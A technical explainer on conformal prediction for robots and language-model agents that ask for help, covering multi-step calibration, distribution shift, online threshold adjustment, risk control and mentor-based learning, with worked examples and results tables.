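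A designer can still use the classifier to look for kinds of task where coverage may be low. The classifier estimates coverage for each task, so the designer can read the tasks with the lowest estimates, work out what they have in common, and name a kind based on that. Checking whether coverage for that kind is actually low requires fresh examples, because a group chosen for its failures will show low coverage partly by chance.

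The number of labelled examples needed to detect low coverage depends on how large the shortfall is. If true coverage for one kind of task is 80% instead of 90%, it takes about 80 labelled tasks of that kind to have an 80% chance of noticing. If that kind makes up 1% of all tasks, getting 80 of them takes about 8,000 randomly sampled tasks. Total failure takes far fewer examples to confirm, because if coverage were 90%, three fresh tasks in a row would all be misses only once in a thousand times.

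## Does the guarantee hold over many steps and in new surroundings?

Even with a separate threshold for each dangerous kind of task, the guarantee covers only one decision at a time and assumes that future tasks of each kind come from the same source as the calibration tasks. But a robot that clears a table makes many decisions in a row, and its owner may move it to a kitchen where nobody has calibrated it.

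### From one step to a whole task

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and at each step the prediction set contains the right action 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten sets contain the right action with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real steps are rarely independent, so the probability could be anywhere from 50%, if no task ever had more than one miss, to 95%, if all the misses fell on the same 5% of tasks. Coverage per step doesn't show where in that range a robot falls.

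A designer could divide the allowed failures among the steps. For 85% success over ten steps, each step would get ε = 0.015, and the chance of at least one miss during the task would be at most 15%, however the misses were related. But if hard steps tend to occur in the same tasks, this is stricter than necessary and the robot asks needless questions. Ren and colleagues criticise some earlier conformal methods in robotics for being too conservative in this way.

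Calibrating on single steps also breaks exchangeability, because the robot's actions change what it sees next. If a sorting robot puts the egg on the wrong plate, the next prompt describes an arrangement that may not appear in the calibration data. Steps within a task also resemble each other, so 400 tasks of ten steps each are not 4,000 exchangeable examples.

### KnowNo's worst-step score

KnowNo gives each calibration task a single score, taken from its worst step. A person labels the right action at every step, and each prompt is written as if the robot had acted correctly at every earlier step. The program finds the step where the model gave the right action its lowest probability, and the task's score is one minus that probability. If the right actions in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.90, the task would score 0.65. The program then ranks 400 whole tasks by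 score, rather than 400 individual decisions.

A new task's worst-step score is at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − ε, by the proof by ranks. A robot can't calculate this score partway through a task, because it depends on later steps. But the robot can apply the same threshold at each step using only the current prompt, because the lowest of several probabilities is at least 1 − q̂ exactly when all of them are.

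The calibration prompts all follow correct actions, so the proof must also show that the robot stays on that path:

1. The first prompt comes from the same source as the first prompts in calibration.
2. As in a single-step task, if the set contains the right action, the robot carries it out, either alone or after asking.
3. The next prompt then follows a correct action, as in calibration, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.
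4. The robot leaves the path only when a set misses the right action. That task already counts as a failure, so later mistakes can't raise the failure rate.

A helper's mistake also takes the robot off the path, and the helper has more chances to make one in a long task. If the helper answers a fraction h of requests wrongly, the failure rate for whole tasks is at most ε plus h times the average number of requests per task. In the food-sorting experiment, the robot asked for help on 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times per trial of three decisions. A helper who was wrong 5% of the time would therefore lower the guaranteed success rate from 75% to about 66%.

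The whole-task guarantee also needs a looser threshold. If a task had ten independent and equally hard steps, an 85% target would put q̂ at the 98.4th percentile of the single-step scores, instead of the 85th. When the hard steps cluster in a few tasks, calibration gives a stricter threshold than this. Questions still accumulate over a task. If a robot asks on 58% of steps and a trial has three unrelated decisions, it will ask at least once in 93% of trials, close to the 92% that Ren and colleagues measured.

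### Longer missions and robot teams

*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applies worst-step calibration to missions with up to six sub-tasks, such as delivering an apple to one place and then a pen to another. The system, HERACLEs, takes the order of the sub-tasks from a logical formula. A conventional planning program picks the next sub-task, and the language model chooses only the actions for it. If the prediction set contains several actions, the system first looks for another sub-task that would also advance the mission, and asks a person only if there is none.

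With a 90% target and Llama 2 13B, the help rate was 9% for HERACLEs and 81% for KnowNo. With Llama 3 8B, the rates were 20% and 67%. Much of the gap is probably because HERACLEs gives the model shorter problems to solve. With help switched off, GPT-3.5 planned 93% of the hardest missions correctly when it received one sub-task at a time. It planned only 14% correctly when it received the whole mission at once, with the same way of choosing actions. These are old models, and someone has to write the logical formula. The proof also assumes one correct plan per mission, so it is unclear whether it covers a robot that switches sub-tasks whenever it is unsure. Switching favors steps on which the model is confident, and the model will be wrong about some of them.

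*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the approach to teams of robots. Treating a team as one robot quickly becomes impractical, because three robots with 17 possible actions each have 4,913 joint actions. The robots therefore choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices. Each robot has its own prediction set, so a person can tell which one needs help. The guarantee still assumes that the robots carry out their actions without error.

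### Calibrating whole routes

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) compares step-level and whole-task calibration for agents that follow written directions through a building. At each viewpoint, the agent moves to another viewpoint or stops. The team tested four navigation policies (the models that choose the moves) on R2R, a set of route instructions, and two of those policies also on REVERIE, where the agent has to find an object. The team calibrated in buildings that the policies had seen in training and tested in new ones.

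The baseline pooled all the steps and treated each as a separate calibration example. Episode-Normalized Conformal Prediction (ENCP) uses one worst-step score per route, as KnowNo does. It also divides each score by 2 minus the policy's highest probability, which loosens the threshold at steps where the policy is unsure. With q̂ = 0.5, for example, an action needs a probability of at least 0.45 to meet the threshold if the policy's first choice has 0.9, but only 0.20 if its first choice has 0.4.

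The table shows the share of steps on which the set contained the right action. The target was 90%, and the scores were based on one minus the probability.

| Policy and instructions | Pooled steps: coverage | Average set | ENCP: coverage | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, R2R | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| HAMT, R2R | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (PREVALENT), R2R | 87.3% | 2.7 | 97.2% | 4.5 |
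| Recurrent VLN-BERT (OSCAR), R2R | 88.6% | 3.1 | 97.1% | 4.5 |
| DUET, REVERIE | 87.1% | 5.3 | 97.5% | 8.8 |
| HAMT, REVERIE | 92.9% | 4.3 | 99.0% | 5.3 |

In Feliren and colleagues' results, pooling fell short of the target in every case except HAMT on REVERIE, where it exceeded all three targets they tried. They nevertheless write that it fell short in every case.

ENCP has higher step coverage partly because its 90% target is for whole routes, so it has to cover well over 90% of steps. At similar step coverage, ENCP produced larger sets than pooling, in exchange for a guarantee about the whole route. For HAMT on R2R, pooled calibration with a 90% target covered 88.3% of steps with 2.4 actions per set on average, while ENCP with an 80% target covered 88.8% with 3.1.

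Pooling can also produce an agent that never asks for help. In the version of the adaptive score used here, the policy's first choice always scores 0. If the target is 70% and that choice is right on more than 70% of pooled steps, the threshold is 0 and every set contains only the first choice. This happened with both DUET and HAMT. With whole-route calibration, the threshold is 0 only if the first choice was right at every step on about 70% of routes.

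The team also trained a small neural network to decide how much to adjust each score. The network made the sets larger for all four policies without consistently improving coverage. For DUET, the average set grew from 6.8 actions to 7.6.

### What help added, and what the guarantee left out

On R2R, Feliren and colleagues then gave DUET a simulated helper that supplied the right action whenever the set held more than a chosen number of actions.

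| Agent asks when the set has | Routes completed | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 71.2% | 0% |
| more than 15 actions | 76.9% | 6.4% |
| more than 8 actions | 91.1% | 32.3% |
| more than 1 action | 98.8% | 68.7% |

Most of the gain in success came with an ask rate of 32.3%, and raising the rate to 68.7% added only 7.7 percentage points. But in the two middle rows, the agent often acts on its first choice while several other actions are still in the set, and conformal prediction gives no guarantee about that choice.

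The helper in this simulation knew the goal and the full map, never made a mistake, and could supply the right action even when the set didn't contain it. A miss therefore did no harm as long as the agent asked. A person who had to choose from the set would correct fewer routes.

ENCP warns that its coverage result does not certify runs in which the agent gets help, because each intervention changes what the agent sees next. Its coverage tests let the policy choose its own moves, including wrong turns. An agent with a good helper makes fewer wrong turns and so faces a different mix of situations. KnowNo avoids this mismatch by calibrating along the correct path. A navigation team could do the same, as long as the agent asked for help whenever its prediction set contained more than one action.

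### How deployment breaks exchangeability

ENCP also reports coverage in both familiar and new surroundings. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, average whole-route coverage over 300 random splits was within 0.2 percentage points of each target. When the test routes were in unseen buildings, whole-route coverage dropped, and only one of the six combinations of policy and instructions, HAMT on REVERIE, stayed above its target.

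Yet ENCP met every target for step coverage in those unseen buildings, so a designer who checked only the steps would have found nothing wrong. If a route had six decisions and misses were independent, 96.5% coverage per step would leave only 81% of routes without a miss.

A new building is one of several ways an agent can leave the conditions of its calibration:

- It meets new people. For one owner, "my mug" is the blue one, and for the next it is the white one.
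- Its developer updates the model. A newer model may be right more often but also more confident when it is wrong, so the old q̂ no longer fits its scores. The designer can rerun the saved calibration tasks, but if the new model writes different options, a person has to label them again.
- People change how they ask. An owner who is tired of being asked about bowls may start saying "the plastic bowl". Another may come to trust the robot and give shorter, vaguer instructions.
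- Its own actions change later tasks. A robot that always puts drinks in the top drawer will eventually find that drawer full.

Some of these changes make tasks easier and raise coverage, but a change that makes hard tasks more common lowers it. The earlier robot covered 94.7% of routine tasks and no hazardous ones, so its overall coverage was 90% when 5% of tasks were hazardous. If the owner takes up cooking and the hazardous share rises to 20%, coverage falls to 76%, although the robot behaves exactly as before on each kind of task.

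### Reweighting the calibration tasks

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to correct for a change in how often each situation occurs. The program weights each calibration score by how common its situation is in use divided by how common it was in calibration, then uses these weights when it sets the threshold. The threshold gets stricter if easy situations have become more common and looser if hard ones have.

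For the robot whose owner took up cooking, each hazardous calibration task gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each routine one gets a weight of 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. Routine tasks can now provide at most 80% coverage, so a 90% target raises the threshold to 0.9, which is high enough to cover the hazardous tasks too. The robot then asks for help on every hazardous task, but it also asks on about 90% of tasks overall.

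The guarantee is again average coverage of at least 1 − ε, now over the new mix of tasks. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases from the original mix but only 82.2% after they changed the mix. With the correct weights, coverage rose to 90.8%.

In practice, the designer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell old situations from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights, which requires no labels for the right answers. In the wing data this gave 91.0% coverage, but those data had only five features. A classifier trained on a robot's prompts might identify the new kitchen by an air fryer that never appeared in calibration, and the estimated weight would be infinite. If only the shares of a few named kinds of situation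 have changed, comparing those shares directly is much easier.

Reweighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common approximation for the number of examples it is still worth is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

When hazards rise from 5% to 20% of tasks, 400 calibration tasks have an effective sample size of about 271. If hazards rise from 1% to 20%, the effective sample size is only about 86, because four hazardous examples carry a fifth of the total weight. The loss can be even larger for guarantees about one fixed calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group is about 21 times as common in use as in calibration. Any bound that scales with that largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, with 19 examples instead of 400.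 The paper develops tighter bounds for this reason.

Two assumptions limit what reweighting can fix. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that every situation the agent meets in use must also have been possible in calibration. No weight can help with an induction hob if none of the calibration kitchens could have had one. The right answer must also depend on the situation in the same way as before, so reweighting can't correct for a new owner who means a different mug by the same words. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for cases where some right answers have become more or less common but the situations that go with each answer have not changed.

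### Limits on lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues took a different approach in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). They don't assume a particular kind of change, and instead limit how much coverage it can cost. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result as

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ.

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight on calibration task i after rescaling, and the designer must choose the weights in advance. The distance dᵢ measures how much the probabilities change if task i swaps places with the new task. It ranges from 0, when the swap makes no difference, to 1. For exchangeable tasks every distance is 0, so the usual guarantee holds.

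Suppose 200 of a robot's 400 calibration tasks come from its current owner, with distance 0, and the other 200 from its previous owner, with distance 0.2. With equal weights, the robot could lose up to 10 percentage points of coverage. If each task from the previous owner gets a tenth of the weight of one from the current owner, the maximum loss falls to 1.8 points.

For gradual change, Barber and colleagues suggest giving older tasks less weight. If each task counts 1% less than the one after it, all the past tasks together have at most 99 times the weight of the new task. The new task then has at least 1% of the total weight, so with any ε below 0.01 the robot would have to keep every option.

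The designer usually can't measure the distances, so the bound rarely gives a coverage figure that the designer can promise. It mainly shows that coverage falls gradually as conditions change. It can also be far too pessimistic, since the distance between two kitchens with different furniture may be near 1 even if the robot does equally well in both.

Robust conformal methods use this reasoning to set a stricter threshold. The designer decides how large a change to protect against, and the method covers at least 1 − ε of tasks from any source within that distance. For 85% coverage when the new source differs from the old one by at most 0.05 on the same scale of 0 to 1, the designer can calibrate for 90%. HERACLEs' developers mention this as a possible extension but did not test it. The robot asks more questions whether or not the change happens, and nobody can check whether the chosen distance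 is large enough without data from the new kitchen.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold as results come in. The program keeps a working failure rate, a, and updates it after every task:

new a = old a + γ·(ε − miss).

The miss is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.045, which loosens the threshold. A covered task raises a by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one task in ten is a miss.

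The guarantee follows because a can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the set contains every option, so there are no misses and a rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so every task is a miss and a falls. The rises and falls must therefore nearly cancel, which can happen only if the average miss rate approaches ε. After T tasks,

|average miss rate − ε| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT),

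where a₁ is the starting value. This holds for any sequence of tasks, even one that an opponent designed.

But the limit takes a long time to become useful. With a₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value used in the paper, the right side is 181/T. A robot that handles 20 requests a day would have to run for about two and a half years before the formula guaranteed a miss rate within one percentage point of ε. With γ = 0.05, it would take about three months, but the threshold would fluctuate more.

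The adaptive method did much better than this worst case on real data. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed four on which a fixed threshold clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On all 12, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than chance would explain. They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply where the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%.

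The choice of score still mattered. Measuring the stock forecasts' errors in absolute terms, instead of relative to the predicted volatility, made the adaptive method's coverage swing much further from the target.

### A good average with one bad period

A long-run average does not show when the misses occur. Suppose a robot uses ε = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.10. It handles 90 easy tasks and then 10 hazardous ones, on which the model assigns the right action a very low probability.

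| Tasks | Kind | Misses | Working failure rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | easy | 0 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| 31–60 | easy | 0 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 61–90 | easy | 0 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| 91–100 | hazardous | 10 | 0.55 to 0.10 |

The average miss rate was exactly the intended 10%, but the robot failed on every hazardous task. The online adjustment made this worse because each easy task tightened the threshold slightly. By the time the hazardous tasks began, the program was keeping only options that scored in the lowest 45%.

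The designer could cap a at ε. In this example, the robot would then miss the first three hazards, after which a would be below 0 and the set would contain every option for the other seven. The upper limit on the average miss rate would still approach ε, but the rate itself could stay well below ε, and the robot would then ask more questions than the target requires.

Gibbs and Candès also showed that coverage at a single moment is close to the target on average, but only if conditions change slowly and the data follow a particular statistical model. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds coverage over shorter periods without assuming that model or knowing the size of the change beforehand. The bound still requires coverage to change smoothly with the threshold, which it may not do for a hazard that stays uncovered until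 the threshold reaches 0.9.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) reports that making the threshold adjustments suitably smaller over time preserves the long-run average and, if conditions are stable, lets the threshold settle on the right value. But once the adjustments are small, the robot responds slowly to later changes in its surroundings.

A designer could run a separate update for each named kind of task, but the updates for rare kinds would adjust very slowly. If a robot handles 20 requests a day and 1% are hazardous, it gets about 73 hazardous tasks a year. With γ = 0.05, the formula would still allow a miss rate of up to 36% on those tasks after the first year, against a target of 10%.

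### Feedback on unassisted actions

To update *a*, the program has to know after each task whether the set contained the right answer. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the sets respond to new data but updates *a* in the same way, using only those results. Stock prices and vote counts become public soon after the forecast. Gibbs and Candès note that their method is specific to cases like these, and they list answers that arrive late or in batches as open problems.

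A help-seeking agent gets feedback whenever it asks, because the person picks an option or rejects them all, but it may get none when it acts without asking. For example, the owner might not notice that the robot put the wrong soda in the drawer, or might fix the mistake without telling the robot.

Suppose the program counts a task as a success whenever nobody reports an error. In the earlier notation, s is the share of tasks with a miss that a person could stop, and u is the share with an unassisted error. The program records only the misses in s, so the update pushes s towards ε. The total failure rate, s + u, therefore approaches ε + u instead of ε. Each unreported error also raises *a* slightly, which makes the robot a little more willing to act alone.

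An owner could instead check a random tenth of the robot's unassisted actions, and the program could count each miss found as ten. The recorded miss rate would then be right on average. But each miss would move the threshold about ten times as far, so the designer would need a smaller γ and the robot would adapt more slowly. Checking also happens after the action, so the program would loosen its threshold for metal bowls only after the robot had put one in the microwave.

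## Can the guarantee be placed on harm instead of on errors?

Every guarantee so far limits the rate of failures, so a wrong drink and a kitchen fire use up the same share of ε. Suppose the designer rates the harm of a wrong drink at 1 and of a fire at 1,000, and 1% of requests could end in a fire. Two robots each handle 1,000 requests and fail on 100 of them.

| | Wrong drinks | Fires | Success rate | Total harm | Harm per task |
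|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100 | 0.1 |
| Robot B | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10,090 | 10.1 |

Both robots meet a 90% target, but Robot B does about a hundred times as much harm. It fails on every hazardous request, which the ε/w bound allows for any kind of task this rare. A separate threshold for hazardous requests would help if the designer had named them in advance. The designer could also account for the harm of each error in the calibration.

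### Calibrating on cost

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replaced the count of misses with a loss, which can be any number up to a fixed maximum B. The loss must never rise as the prediction sets grow. For a robot, it could be the cost of failing at the task if the set misses the right action, and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses α, the average loss to accept per task, and the program picks the strictest threshold at which

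(sum of the N calibration losses + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is the largest possible loss on the new task, which the method assumes because the actual loss is not yet known. If the tasks are exchangeable, the new task's expected loss is then at most α. When every miss has a loss of 1, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ ε, which is ordinary conformal prediction.

Even if the calibration losses are all zero, the left side is still B/(N + 1), so α can't go below that. The designer therefore needs

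N ≥ B/α − 1.

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 and α is 1, calibration needs at least 999 examples. With exactly 999, the losses must add up to zero, so the threshold must be loose enough to prevent any wrong drinks in calibration. With 1,999 examples, the losses can add up to 1,000, which is one fire or 1,000 wrong drinks. If no threshold meets the condition, the program uses the most cautious setting, and the robot asks about everything.

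If a fire has a harm score of 1,000, an α of 1 allows one fire in every thousand tasks. A robot that handles 20 requests a day could start a fire every 50 days on average and stay within the guarantee. To limit it to one fire in ten years, or 73,000 requests, the designer would need at least 72,999 calibration examples.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, including outlining polyps in medical images and answering questions from Wikipedia. Across 1,000 random splits of each dataset, the average loss came within 0.0013 of the target. But no loss in these tests could exceed 1, and the calibration sets had 1,000 to 30,000 examples, so the B term was tiny. The results therefore support the theory but don't show how the method performs when a loss is rare and enormous.

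### When larger sets don't reduce harm

A designer might prefer to count only the harm from unassisted errors. KnowNo acts without help only when its prediction set contains exactly one option. As the threshold loosens on a hazardous task, the harm can therefore go from 0 with an empty set to 1,000 with one option, then back to 0 with two. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that rise and fall like this, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its upper bound B, whatever α the designer chose.

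Their remedy is to assign each task the largest loss it would have at the current threshold or any looser one. For the robot, this means treating an empty set as if the robot had acted on its first choice. The guarantee then covers the average harm from unassisted errors.

The remedy works less well if questions also count toward the loss. Suppose each one adds 0.5. The most cautious robot always asks, so the corrected loss is at least 0.5 at every threshold, and no α below 0.5 is achievable.

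*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy, which corrects each task's own loss curve, with correcting the average curve. The corrected average is lower, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps: a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, and that stability controls the risk. Other stable procedures could therefore have a guarantee even if their losses sometimes rise.

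### A disaster missing from the calibration data

The guarantee limits the average harm, taken over both the new task and the calibration data, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in their textbook. Averaging matters more for harm than for coverage, because a few rare events can make up most of the total harm.

Suppose hazards make up 0.2% of tasks for the earlier robot, which is confidently wrong about every hazard. The designer calibrates on 999 examples with B = 1,000 and α = 1. The chance that none of these examples is hazardous is 13.5%. In that case the threshold depends only on routine tasks, and the robot gets every hazard wrong, for an expected harm of 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 per task, twice the limit. If at least one hazard does appear, the threshold has to cover it, and in this example that covers all the others too. The average harm over many designers is about 0.27 per task, so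 the guarantee holds, but roughly one designer in seven gets a robot that exceeds the limit.

If the hazard comes up once in 10,000 tasks, a calibration set of 999 tasks has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A robot that always failed on it would add 0.1 to the average harm, well below α.

The designer also has to assign a numerical loss to every kind of failure, and the guarantee doesn't hold if a loss can exceed B. When the robot moves to a new kitchen, the bound on the extra loss is proportional to B, so a change that would reduce coverage only slightly can add a lot of expected harm.

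### Risk-calibrated robots

In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) developed Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), a system for robots that have to guess what a person intends. RCIP plans an action for each likely intention and asks only if the actions differ. If "vegetables" and "produce" go in the same bin, the robot doesn't need to know which one the person meant.

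RCIP calibrates both the probability threshold and a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. It tries 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures on 400 example scenarios. For each combination, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the designer's limit, and keeps the combination only if it can reject that hypothesis. With 99% confidence over the draw of the scenarios, every combination it keeps has a risk within the limit. Because RCIP tests each combination directly, the guarantee doesn't require the loss to fall as the sets grow.

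The designer can limit several risks at once, such as the error rate and the help rate. If no combination of settings satisfies both limits, the designer learns this before deployment. In tasks with several steps, the limit on the help rate is weaker, because a wrong action can take the robot into situations that calibration didn't cover.

| Task | RCIP: right plan | Asked for help | KnowNo: right plan | Asked for help |
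|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles in narrow hallways (simulated) | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% |
| Moving around a person at home (simulated) | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% |
| Sorting objects into three bins | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% |
| Two-armed sorting | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% |

RCIP asked for less help at about the same success rate. The 0% in the second row is hard to explain, because a robot that always acted on the model's first choice got only 61% of those plans right.

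These experiments limited how often the robot erred or asked for help, and they counted every error equally. The method accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so a designer could score a fire as 1 and a wrong drink as 0.001. Limiting the average loss to 0.001 with 99% confidence would take at least 4,603 examples.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

KnowNo's rule depends only on the number of options in the set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) instead start from a table that gives the value of each action under each possible truth. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, they prove that someone who knows only that the sets have 1 − α coverage should compare the lowest value each action could have within the set, and choose the action for which it is highest. This is one answer to Hullman and colleagues' complaint that the optimal use of a prediction set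 is underdefined.

Their main experiment used chest X-rays. Part of the table reads:

| Truth | No action | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

If the set contains both diagnoses, the worst results for the three actions are 0, 2 and 4, so the rule orders more tests, the action whose worst result is 4. A doctor who maximised the average value, and thought there was a 90% chance that the patient was healthy, would do nothing, because doing nothing has an average value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 4.4 for testing.

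An agent that asks for help can treat asking as one of its possible actions. The robot would then ask about the two bowls because the wrong choice could start a fire, but it might bring either a Coke or a Sprite without asking if the wrong drink would bother its owner less than an interruption.

Kiyani and colleagues also consider a cautious agent that wants the highest value it can secure with probability 1 − α, which investors call value at risk. They prove that even if this agent knew all the true probabilities, it could do no better than to apply the worst-case rule to a well-designed prediction set. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), approximates those sets and keeps the coverage guarantee.

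On the X-rays, maximising the average value led to no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. RAC with α = 0.02 cut this to below 10% and lowered the average value by less than 5%. The result depends on the table, which the team built with help from an AI model. In that table, more testing is never a terrible choice.

Value at risk also does not measure how bad the remaining outcomes are. Robots A and B both avoid harm on 90% of tasks, so they score the same at α = 0.1. If the set leaves out the one diagnosis that would make an action disastrous, the worst-case rule does not account for it.

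### A guarantee for each action

RAC's promise is an average over all its decisions, so safe results from "more tests" can make up for bad ones from "no action". In June 2026, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, required the promise to hold separately for each action:

P(the result is at least as good as promised, given that the agent chose action a) ≥ 1 − α.

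This is harder than calibrating on groups defined in advance, because changing a threshold also changes which cases receive each action. The algorithm fits a separate threshold for each action, all at the same time. It includes the new case in the fit, as the method of Gibbs and colleagues does for overlapping groups.

The table compares the two algorithms on the same X-ray task at α = 0.05.

| | RAC | Guarantee for each action |
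|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Average set, out of four diagnoses | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| Chose "no action" | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Chose "more tests" | 68.4% | 91.3% |

The new algorithm ordered a third more tests, which suggests that the improvement comes from excessive caution. Zhu and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the sets grew by only 3.7%. A robot that asked for help a third more often would go from asking on 68% of tasks to asking on 91%.

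In a separate test of one uncommon action, the target coverage was 95%. Actual coverage was about 93%, compared with 87% for RAC. The shortfall appeared even before the team made the action rarer in the calibration data. Sampling noise or the approximate fitting procedure could explain it, but a designer should check coverage for each action on fresh data.

This kind of guarantee would limit a robot's error rate when it runs the microwave, which ordinary coverage doesn't do. That rate would still be an average over everything the robot heats, metal or not. The theory also requires a fixed, finite list of actions, but KnowNo's language model writes new options for each request.

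### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns during use by asking a mentor, without conformal prediction or a calibration set. One catastrophe is enough to ruin the whole run, so the paper multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each task instead of averaging them. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each task, the average is also 99.9%, but its chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000.

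Their first theorem shows that if the share of tasks on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the safe action in one region gives no information about the next. There are more regions than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up until a catastrophe is nearly certain.

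The second theorem shows that the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor under these assumptions:

- The mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation.
- The mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in one place.
- The mentor is almost always safe. The theorem holds without this, but being as safe as a dangerous mentor is worth little.

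The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidate rules and asks the mentor at random times to check which rules match the mentor's choices. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in any similar earlier situation. Over T tasks, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of values used to describe a situation. The share of tasks on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)).

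These rates show how demanding the guarantee can be. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows the trend but does not predict actual values.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million tasks with a question | Tasks needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 64 times as many |
| 2 | 25% | about 1,000 times |
| 5 | 53% | about 4 million times |
| 10 | 72% | about 4 trillion times |

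Language models represent a request with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so this bound would allow an agent built on one to ask almost every time. The bound is only an upper limit, and an agent with very repetitive tasks might ask far less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward when some actions can't be undone. Its bound also depends exponentially on n.

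The assumption about similar situations is the one most likely to fail in the kitchen. Two requests to heat soup may be nearly identical except for the material of the bowl. Unless the agent's measure of similarity puts metal and plastic far apart, the agent will do with a metal bowl what the mentor did with a plastic one.

### What each approach must know beforehand

| Approach | What the designer must supply | What it limits |
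|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | the cost of each calibration failure, and the largest possible cost | average harm per task |
| RCIP | a finite list of intentions, and a limit for each risk | each of those risks |
| RAC | a value for every action under every possible truth | how often a result is worse than promised |
| Guarantee for each action | the same values, and a finite list of actions | the same, within each action |
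| Learning from a mentor | a class of rules that includes the mentor's, a measure of similarity, and a safe mentor | total chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's |

The four calibrated methods also need labelled examples from the conditions the agent will meet. The mentor's agent gets its labels by asking questions during use. None of the five methods can identify metal in a microwave as dangerous unless that information comes from the costs, the values or the mentor.

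### Rules that always require a question

A designer can supply that knowledge directly by requiring the agent always to ask before certain actions, as suggested earlier for rare hazards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes earlier research that assumes the agent knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe. A mandatory-ask rule needs only a list of actions that might cause catastrophe, such as starting the microwave, lighting the stove or cutting near a person.

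A rule that turns each recognised hazard into a question applies however confident the model is, so it addresses confident mistakes. In the fruit-cutting test, this rule would have made GPT-4o mini ask in all 100 trials instead of none.

A rule can also reduce the number of calibration examples needed. If it covers every action that could cause a loss of 1,000, and the worst remaining failure causes a loss of 10, the minimum calibration set for α = 1 falls from 999 examples to 9. With the original 999 examples, the designer could lower α to 0.01.

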